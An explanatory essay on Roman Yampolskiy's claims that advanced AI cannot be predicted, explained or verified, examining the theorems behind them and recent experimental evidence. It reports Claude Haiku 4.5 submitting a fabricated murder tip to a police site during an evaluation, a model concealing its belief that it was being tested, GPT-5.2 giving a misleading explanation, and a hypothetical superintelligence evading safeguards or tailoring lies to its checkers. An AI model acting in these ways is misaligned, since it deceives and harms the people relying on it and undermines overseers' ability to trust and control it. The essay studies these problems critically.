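# Roman Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments: can advanced AI be predicted, explained or verified?

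## The claims, the papers and the theorems they borrow

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he directs the Cyber Security Lab. Since 2016 he has argued, in a series of papers and then a book, that people will never be able to fully predict, explain or verify what advanced AI does, and therefore cannot control it. He presents these claims as impossibility results, which in mathematics are proofs that no method can do a certain job. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, which in these papers means a system smarter than any person.

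In the first paper in the series, *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy asked who checks the checker of a mathematical proof, and extended the question to software and AI. *Physica Scripta* published the paper in July 2017 under a new title, *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques*. *Unpredictability of AI* and *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* followed close together in 2019. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy used evidence from several fields to argue more broadly that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in May 2022. In 2021, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic circulated a survey of impossibility results from many disciplines, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2023 as *Impossibility Results in AI*.

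The book, *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), follows nearly the same order as the papers. After an introduction, it has chapters on unpredictability, on unexplainability and incomprehensibility, and on unverifiability, which is the oldest topic but comes third here. A chapter on "unownability", or whether anyone can own an advanced AI, comes before the one on uncontrollability. The other seven chapters cover pathways to danger, accidents, personhood, consciousness, "personal universes", the difference between human and general intelligence, and skepticism.

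Five claimed limits matter here. Brcic gives one-line definitions of them on a web page, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, that closely follow the wording of the papers:

- **Unpredictability:** our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals.
- **Unexplainability:** the impossibility of explaining certain AI decisions in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible.
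- **Incomprehensibility:** the impossibility, for any human, of completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain AI decisions.
- **Unverifiability:** a basic limit on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents with complete certainty.
- **Uncontrollability:** the claim that humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

The first four set perfection as the standard, with words like "precisely", "fully" and "completely". Efforts that fall short of perfection can still achieve a good deal, and Yampolskiy grants this in places. He writes in the unpredictability paper that people may still predict such a system better than chance, and can strive for safer AI even though perfectly safe AI is unattainable.

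Yampolskiy's claims draw on famous theorems about computation and proof, but his arguments depend on them to varying degrees. The main argument in the 2016 paper is a regress, in which every checker needs another checker. Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem appear in a list of further obstacles, alongside hardware failures and impenetrable proofs. In the unpredictability paper, he cites Rice's theorem as a related result, but his proof doesn't use it. Still, the theorems give the project much of its authority, and they are easy to misread.

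### The halting problem

A program given some input either finishes eventually or runs forever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and reports, correctly and in finite time, whether the program will finish. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

No such algorithm exists. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, and the proof is short. Suppose somebody did have a perfect halting tester, `halts(p, x)`, which returns "true" if program `p` stops on input `x` and "false" if it doesn't. The text of a program is just data, so one can feed a program its own text. Now write this:

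```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if the tester returns "true", meaning that `contrary` stops, and it stops at once if the tester returns "false". Either answer is wrong, so the tester is not perfect, and the same method produces a counterexample for any other proposed tester.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with every program listed down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. Each cell records whether the program in that row stops on the input in that column, and the diagonal cells show what each program does when given its own text. Given any program as input, `contrary` does the opposite of what the diagonal cell records for that program, so it differs from every row and cannot have a row of its own. But if the tester existed,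 `contrary` would be an ordinary program and would need a row.

Computer scientists call this kind of yes-or-no question undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in all of its infinitely many cases. A tester may still be right about a huge number of programs.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost any question about what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the theorem exactly in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Number all programs, and let φₓ be the function that program number *x* computes. It is a *partial* function, because the program may never produce an answer on some inputs. Let *S* be the set of functions with the property of interest. If *S* contains at least one computable partial function and leaves out at least one, then no algorithm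 decides, for every *x*, whether φₓ belongs to *S*.

The theorem applies only to properties that are non-trivial and semantic. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how the code is written.

The easiest way to see why it holds is through an example about safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligent machines. Replying to them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge laid out the core of the argument as a tiny program, in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). With the names slightly changed, it runs:

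```
def wrapper():
    P()                  # any program at all
    unsafe_function()    # reached only if P stops
```

Suppose a perfect safety checker exists, which can read the code of any program and correctly report whether that program will ever call the unsafe function. We could then use it to find out whether any program P halts, without running P. We would write a wrapper whose first line runs P and whose second line calls the unsafe function, then give the wrapper to the checker. The wrapper reaches its second line if and only if P halts, so the checker's answer would also show whether P halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

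P might call the unsafe function itself and then loop forever, which would make the wrapper unsafe even though P never halts. To prevent this, the wrapper can run P in a simulation that blocks P's outside effects without changing whether P halts.

The general proof works the same way. It assumes that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property in question. (If such a program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one decides the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program *g* has it. We can then build a new program that, on any input *y*, first runs P silently and then computes *g*(*y*). If P halts, the new program computes exactly what *g* computes, so it has the property. If P doesn't halt, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether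 the new program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

It matters a great deal where the word "every" goes. Yampolskiy's one-sentence version, in the unpredictability paper, is that no effective method can decide whether "a program" will exhibit a particular non-trivial behaviour. A reader could take this to mean that programs in general are inscrutable. What Rice proved is that no *one* method is right about *every* program. CSER makes the difference vivid with a program that amounts to a single line:

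```
print("I am not dangerous")
```

If a program only prints a sentence and stops, anyone who reads it can see that it never calls an unsafe function, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving it.

Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable in the technical sense, so the question of whether one particular program halts is always decidable. One trivial algorithm always outputs "yes", another always outputs "no", and one of them must be correct. We may not know which, but that is a different kind of difficulty from undecidability.

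The theorem also does not rule out a checker that sometimes declines to answer. Such a tool could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" without ever being wrong, but it would fail to approve some safe programs. Engineers can also write a program with its proof in mind from the start, and much of formal verification (the mathematical proof that software meets its specification) works this way. CSER cites as a success an operating system whose correct implementation researchers have guaranteed with this approach.

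The restriction to semantic properties leaves another, narrower opening. Whether a program's description has at most 100 states is a question about its form, and an algorithm can settle it by counting. Gumbau Mezquita points out that this helps little, because safety concerns what a system does. That seems right, but form can sometimes guarantee behaviour. A program built only from simple instructions that each finish, with no loops and no function calls, always stops, and a checker can confirm this from the text alone. Such restrictions also limit what the program can do, and how far they would limit an AI is in dispute. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, but CSER replies that engineers could in principle build one that does not.

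### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

One of the two silly algorithms is always right about a given program, and a proof might show which one. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, limits this approach. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

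Gödel's own argument was different, but the halting problem gives a quick proof of the same result. Suppose a system F meets the conditions and proves every true statement of the form "program *p* never halts on input *x*". We could then decide whether *p* halts on *x* by running it while going through all possible proofs in F, one after another, looking for a proof that it never halts. Eventually, either *p* would halt or we would find the proof. That proof could be wrong only if *p* did halt. But F has enough arithmetic to retrace any finite computation, so it would then also prove that *p* halts, and F would be inconsistent. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there must be some program that runs forever although F cannot prove that it does.

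If any of this argument's conditions fails, its conclusion can fail too. For example, the theory of real closed fields, roughly the algebra of the real numbers, is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Gumbau Mezquita explains that this is possible because the theory is too weak to define the natural numbers.

Gödel's theorem is also relative to a formal system, so a statement that F cannot prove may be provable in a stronger system, which will have its own gaps. We can infer very little about any particular statement from the existence of gaps. CSER draws an analogy with Pythagoras' theorem, which mathematicians proved despite having no procedure that settles every mathematical claim. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Gödel that some true safety properties of a general AI will be unprovable in any framework adequate for reasoning about it. The theorem guarantees unprovable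 truths about some programs, but it does not show that the safety of a given system is among them. The system's designers may have chosen its structure to make a proof possible.

### The survey of impossibility results

Brcic quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton's warning about impossibility proofs. If somebody proves that no method of type X can solve a problem, Lipton advises looking carefully at methods outside X, and he complains that people who offer such proofs are often careless about whether X covers every possible method. For Rice's theorem, X is a single algorithm that answers correctly about all programs. Much of the argument over Yampolskiy's claims is about what X is in each case.

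Yampolskiy's survey with Brcic amounts to a self-assessment. Its central table lists more than forty results, with his claims alongside those of Gödel, Turing and Rice. One column records whether each result has a proof (Y for yes, N for no, and a dash for an argument that is not rigorous). Another sorts the results by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|
| Deduction | Proof cannot deliver perfect certainty about everything; Rice's and Gödel's theorems belong here |
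| Indistinguishability | Different inner states produce the same data, so no amount of data separates them |
| Induction | Finite experience fits too many possible models |
| Tradeoffs | Several goals cannot all be fully met at once, as in Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | Finding the answer takes too much time or memory |

A last column separates results about formal models from results about systems that learn from data.

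Many of the Y's carry a qualification. The law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, gets a Y "under perfect information and infinite speed". The impossibility of unambiguous communication gets one "under strict assumptions". Three new theorems that Brcic and Yampolskiy add themselves are marked as proof sketches. A Y with such a qualification is much weaker than the unqualified Y beside Rice's theorem, whose proof anyone can check line by line. Brcic and Yampolskiy also write their basic definitions in what they call "lawyerese" instead of strict mathematics. Some of the marks changed between the 2021 preprint and the published version. In a fairly restrained summary, they find that certain theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use, and they conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

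According to Brcic's web page, the proofs about AI work by contradiction and tend to follow one of two patterns. Some use self-reference, as `contrary` does. Others define superintelligence as strictly more intelligent than people, then derive a contradiction from the assumption that a person could match it in some respect. Proofs of the second kind do not use the theorems of Turing, Rice or Gödel, and they are only as strong as their definition of superintelligence.

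## Unpredictability: can people foresee what a smarter system will do?

The 2019 paper on unpredictability contains a proof of the second kind, which depends on the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy gives it in one short paragraph, and it works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
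3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof uses no computability theory, but the paper mentions Rice's theorem and the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility as related results. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its later states faster than by going through each step in between. A single planet's orbit around a star is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without tracing its path day by day. Wolfram argued that many programs allow no such shortcut.

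Irreducibility has little to do with intelligence. Some of Wolfram's examples are rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule. People can still predict what an irreducible program will do, but only by running it.

### Does predicting a decision take the ability to make it?

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which assumes that you make the prediction in your own head and in time to use it. In chess, if you could always work out which move a grandmaster would play in your position before your clock ran out, you could play it yourself and be as good as the grandmaster.

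Suppose instead that an engineer has a second copy of the superintelligence, gives it the same input, and reads off its decision. If the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output, the prediction will be perfect. The engineer can then repeat all the system's decisions without becoming any smarter. The engineer and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence, but this doesn't contradict the definition, which compares the superintelligence with people who have no other superintelligence to consult.

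Running a copy has practical problems. The engineer needs to know the input in advance, many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, and a copy that detects it is being tested may behave differently. If the original is dangerous, running the copy may be dangerous too. These problems are serious, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

Extra time causes a similar difficulty. Given unlimited time and paper, a person with the code and input of any deterministic program, however smart, could work through every step by hand and reach the right decision, though perhaps millions of years late. The proof therefore works only if "predict" means predicting before the decision happens and "smarter" takes speed into account. That is a reasonable way to read the paper, but Yampolskiy doesn't state it explicitly.

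People could also predict all of a smarter system's actions if it truthfully announced each one beforehand, even if they couldn't have come up with any of them. Their predictions would then depend on whether the announcements were honest.

Step 3 depends on what "smart" means. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, someone who always reaches the same decisions as another but needs ten times as much information is less intelligent.

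The argument can still be repaired by defining a system as smarter than a person if, in at least one situation, it finds a better action than that person could come up with alone in the time available. If the person could predict that action, alone and in time, they could have come up with it themselves, which contradicts the definition. So the person will fail to predict at least one of the system's decisions.

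This version is valid, but it does little more than restate the definition, and its conclusion is weak. The missed decision could be a chess move or a clever step in a mathematical proof. The same person might correctly predict thousands of other decisions, including that the system will answer "4" when asked for two plus two. The argument doesn't show that the decisions people miss will be the dangerous ones.

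Failing to predict a system's decisions doesn't by itself show that the system is dangerous. That requires a further argument, which can be built from material in the paper. Yampolskiy takes the term "cognitive uncontainability" from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win with options that people didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. If such an agent were trying to get around human safeguards, people's predictions would tend to fail where failure did the most harm, because people can block the plans they foresee.

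How worrying this is depends on the agent's goals and on how well people already understand the domain. The Arbital contributors point out that human psychology is complicated and that people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. They add that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth. By contrast, chemistry is understood well enough that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

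In the table in *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven but not rigorously, and add the query "definition of superhuman?". They explain that the proof relies on an unstated definition of "unaligned superhuman intelligence". "Unaligned", a word that doesn't appear in the 2019 proof, roughly means that the system's goals conflict with ours. They also accept that the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough, and they leave open how much predictability would be enough. These remarks carry more weight than they would from a critic, because Yampolskiy co-wrote the paper.

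### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

The idea behind the proof is older than the paper. In a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described how writers who tried to extrapolate technology came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The claim that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one is now called Vinge's principle. Yampolskiy notes that an agent that builds a smarter agent, or rewrites its own code, must therefore approve the design without knowing exactly what the result will do.

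People may still be able to predict the outcome of a smarter system's actions, even if they can't predict the actions themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has stressed that the unpredictability of an intelligent agent differs from that of a random number generator. It is hard to predict the individual moves of either a very strong chess program or one that picks its moves at random, but you would expect the strong program to win and the random one to lose.

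*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 to make the point. Some rough numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose you can guess each of Stockfish's moves with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Your chance of guessing all of its moves in a game where it makes 40 is

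0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³,

or about one in a trillion. Even if you guessed each move with probability 0.95, you would get the whole sequence right only about 13% of the time.

Now try to predict the result. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if the stronger player's rating is higher by *D* points, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points, roughly the distance from a good club player to a world champion, this gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. So the observer who has almost no hope of writing down the game in advance can be nearly certain how it will end. A huge number of different games end in a win for the stronger side, and to predict the win you don't have to know which of them will take place.

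Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that our surprise at an agent grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between us. That seems plausible for individual moves in a game, but results become more predictable as the gap grows. With a gap of 200 Elo points, the stronger player's expected score is only 0.76, so an upset is much more likely than it would be with a larger gap.

Yampolskiy recognizes the difference between predicting a system's actions and predicting their outcome. He mentions that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not say which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. But he argues that the real world is more dangerous than chess, because there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The rules of chess limit a program to legal moves, so the worst it can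 do to its opponent is win. People may also know a system's goal only vaguely, as with "make the world better". And if the goal is bad, predicting that the system will achieve it does not make the system safe. I find nothing in the proof that establishes these points, but they explain why knowing the outcome might not be enough for safety.

### What people can still predict

Vinge's "opaque wall" was a stronger claim than the one in the proof, and it drew objections that Yampolskiy quotes at length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that everything beyond the singularity would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a spherical wave, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also suggested that we could forecast in more detail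 by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence would have, since the superintelligence would reshape the world to fit them.

That last suggestion assumes that the creators can give a superintelligence the values they intend, which is a central dispute in AI safety. The physicist Michael Nielsen made a more modest case, calling it "ridiculous" to deny that we can make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI and proposing to start by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Neither claimed to be able to predict every decision, so both could be right even if Yampolskiy's theorem is true.

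Irreducible processes can also be predictable on a larger scale. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules, like Wolfram's rows of black and white cells. For some irreducible automata, they found a coarser rule that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small details, and this coarse version was sometimes reducible. So even when there is no shortcut for predicting every detail of a system, there may be one for predicting something useful. This doesn't show that an AI system has a convenient coarse description, or that such a description would capture the behaviour that matters for safety.

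Yampolskiy accepts that we can make some predictions about the systems we design, and his hope for safer, if not perfectly safe, AI rests on this. He himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on certain instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with almost any final goal.

### Evidence from current models

Researchers can measure how predictable AI systems are in practice. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five predictor models then guessed how each of the 18 would answer a similar question that usually differed in at most two details. They guessed once after seeing only the model's original answer, and once after also reading its explanation.

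The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A predictor that improved from 70% to 80% would score 33%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Several predictors were weaker than the models whose answers they predicted, so a weaker system can make useful predictions about a stronger one.

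Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

People benefit from such explanations as well. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had participants guess a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, and found that they did better after reading its explanations. Another approach is to train one model to forecast another's behavior. The forecasters in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) read a single record of a model's reasoning and predicted, for example, whether it would behave consistently if run again. They beat strong models that only read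 the same record, but this depended on building each forecaster from its target model. This differs considerably from running an exact copy of the target, but it relies on the same advantage.

All these experiments use narrow questions and models that are not superintelligent, so they can't test the theorem. They do show that predictability comes in degrees and that researchers can increase it.

Developers still get surprises outside such experiments. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions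 forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic grouped the case with other unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged their impact minimal.

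This doesn't confirm Yampolskiy's theorem, because such surprises would happen even if the theorem were false. The theorem is about systems smarter than any person, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is not one. Anybody could have made up that tip, and a careful reader of the instructions might have noticed that they left room for it. In the proof, people fail to predict a decision because they aren't smart enough to make it, whereas here they failed to think of an easy one, or to forbid it.

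The case does support the more practical claim that developers can't count on foreseeing everything their systems will do, even when those systems are less capable than they are. Yampolskiy mentions this too, quoting Arbital's observation that a less competent AI may still surprise people by searching among options they find hard to handle. This is a reason to set limits on a system that don't depend on predicting what it will do. Bot Mutiny reports that after the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

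## Unexplainability and incomprehensibility: can its decisions be understood?

After an incident like the false murder tip, people will want to know why the model did it. In his 2019 paper on unexplainability, Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions by an advanced AI, no explanation will be both complete and usable. He divides this into two claims, unexplainability and incomprehensibility.

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are nearly the same claim, but the first is about giving an explanation and the second is about understanding it. If no human can completely understand any accurate explanation of a decision (incomprehensibility), then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible to people (unexplainability). Yampolskiy is writing about a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains, and he grants that people can fully understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe.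 Both claims are about "certain" decisions, so a few easily explained ones don't refute them.

In the paper, "explanation" sometimes means why the model produced a decision and sometimes why the decision is correct. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That shows the move was correct, but not why the program chose it, since the same proof would hold if the program had picked the move at random.

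### A mortgage decision with a hundred inputs

In the paper's main example, a lender's neural network uses a hundred features of an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. The lender could explain a refusal by handing over all hundred features and every weight in the network (the numbers it learned in training), but that is just a copy of the model and wouldn't help the applicant understand the decision. The lender could instead name the one or two most important features. Yampolskiy calls this inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

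But an explanation can leave things out and still be true. Suppose the network adds up points and refuses anyone below zero. (Real networks are more complicated.) An applicant's low income and missed payments contribute −50 points, and the other 98 features can add at most 40 in total. The lender can then give a short, comprehensible and entirely true explanation that it refused the loan because of income and missed payments, and that nothing else in the file could have changed the decision.

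Now suppose those two features contribute only −5 points and the result depends on small amounts from many features, so no pair determines it any more. The lender can still truthfully say that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval, and can check this by running the model again with that income.

In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the 2019 paper doesn't specify what accuracy should be measured against. If an accurate explanation has to include every step, only the full record of the computation, called the execution trace, qualifies. They sum up such an explanation as "I did it, because of how I did it".

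The survey draws a more practical worry from this. Many simplified explanations fit the same decision, and whoever supplies the explanation chooses among them. To get a harmful decision accepted, a system could choose an explanation that sounds harmless, and it would do this better the more information it had about the person checking. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this the "unfairness of explainability" and give only a proof sketch for it. The worry still seems sound, at least when the checker sees only the decision and the explanation. A checker who can rerun the model on altered inputs is in a better position. For example, researchers swapped the sexes in a moral dilemma and found that GPT-5.2's explanation was misleading.

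### Does an explanation have to compress the model?

Yampolskiy tries to turn the mortgage example into a theorem by treating explanation as lossless compression, which shortens data in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but the number of shorter strings, counting the empty one, is only

2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1.

No lossless method can shorten every N-bit string, because it would have to turn two of them into the same shorter string, and nobody could tell afterwards which was the original. Most strings hardly shrink. Only 2^(N−9) − 1 strings have N − 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than one in 2⁹ = 512 N-bit strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

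The counting is right, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which have no obvious pattern. Trained models are not a random sample of these. For example, if a Go program learns only by playing against itself and its training run can be repeated exactly, then the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed are enough to regenerate its millions of weights. The weights therefore have a very short exact description, but reading it wouldn't tell you why the program played a particular move.

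An incompressible program can also be easy to understand. For example, a program could answer yes-or-no questions by looking them up in a long table of coin tosses. The table would almost certainly be incompressible, but anyone could understand that the program answered "yes" because the table's entry for that question was "yes". So a model's compressibility is a poor guide to how well people can understand its decisions. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who wrote in 1998 that the standard measure of compressibility captures the amount of information in a string, not how hard it is to understand.

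He also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He rejects the idea because such a system would sometimes pass over the best decision, which could itself be unsafe. How much this matters depends on the case. A bank might well accept a slightly less accurate credit model so that it can explain its decisions to customers.

### Does an explanation have to be a proof?

Yampolskiy applies Gödel's theorem by mapping the AI's decisions onto conjectures about the natural numbers, and explanations onto proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

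This argument works only if explaining a decision would also prove the matching conjecture. The paper doesn't show that it would, and Yampolskiy admits that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decision. Without that connection, the same reasoning would imply that some ordinary books can't be understood. A librarian could assign a different conjecture to every book in the library, and some books would get unprovable ones, but this wouldn't affect whether anyone could understand those books.

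Gödel's theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that a program made a certain decision. If a program refuses a loan after four million steps, its execution trace is finite. Checking the steps one by one proves that this program, given this application, outputs "refuse", and any formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply can carry out that proof. The unprovable truths that come from the halting problem are statements that some program *never* stops, which no finite trace can show. A trace may be far too long for a person to follow, but that limit doesn't come from Gödel's theorem.

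It may be impossible to prove that a decision is correct, though, and Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) give a rigorous result on this in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They describe a patient who needs a fixed total dose as quickly as possible and can receive two treatments, each with its own dosage rate. The answer is to use only the treatment with the higher rate, or any mixture if the rates are equal. Suppose each rate is given by a computer program that prints better and better approximations. If the rates differ, the approximations will eventually show which is higher, but if they are equal, the comparison never ends.

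For problems like this, Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI can give a correct answer even though neither it nor any other AI can give a logically correct explanation of it. By an explanation they essentially mean a proof. But if the AI had the right answer stored in memory, it would be easy to explain why it gave that answer. They also prove that there can be an AI that, within a time limit, either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or outputs "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single right answer.

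The table in *Impossibility Results in AI* lists both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven, a lower grade than it gives unpredictability. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that both arguments treat an explanation as a proof, and that the 2019 paper defines understanding only vaguely, as checking that proof.

The same table does list a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. Charlesworth defines comprehending a system as being able to produce correct proofs about it, and he allows for agents that make mistakes. He shows that under this definition no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could not explain itself either, which goes further than the theorem. People can often say truthfully why they took an umbrella, even though they can't prove everything about their own brains. The theorem also doesn't rule out someone else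 comprehending the system.

### How far do human limits reach?

Yampolskiy's last argument is that people are not smart enough. We hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, he writes, so a concept that required such a score would be beyond everyone. But IQ scores only rank people against one another, so they can't be used to show whether any such concepts exist. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a score that a bell curve would give to about one person in 10²³.

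His comparison with simpler machines is more precise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. One with *k* states cannot reliably check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by equally many closing ones. There are *k* + 1 possible counts of opening brackets from 0 to *k*, so two different counts, *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state. If *i* closing brackets follow, it will give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong. A slightly stronger machine that can keep a running count solves the problem easily. Yampolskiy thinks people will fail to comprehend a superintelligence's explanations much as the automaton fails with brackets.

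A person with pencil and paper, however, can match any number of brackets by writing down the count. A finite automaton that can read and write on an unlimited paper tape is a Turing machine, which can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Yampolskiy accepts that people belong to the same class as a superintelligence "given infinite time", but says they will fall short in practice. His argument then depends on how long an explanation takes to follow and whether it breaks into pieces that a person can handle. Engineers understand processors with billions of transistors because they can describe them in layers. No theorem in the paper shows whether a superintelligence's decisions would have such layers.

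Yampolskiy also compares us to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. The parents may mention a seed from the father and an egg from the mother, which leaves out nearly everything but is true and gives the child something to build on later, or they may say falsely that a stork brings babies. A superintelligence's simplified explanations could be of either kind. He warns that it could tailor believable lies to each listener's mental capacity, and this seems a more serious danger than missing detail.

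### Reading the inside of current models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of neural networks to work out how the networks reach their outputs, but have had trouble getting a complete picture. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, according to Lindsey, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

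*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do the translation. An activation is a long list of numbers that encodes the model's internal state at some point. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a text description, and a second copy learns to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. This is compression too, but it can lose information, and the reconstruction error gives a measure of how much.

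During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, so text that produces a good reconstruction may not mean what a reader thinks it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

Such checks matter because wrong explanations can easily look right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistics, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Méloux and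 colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

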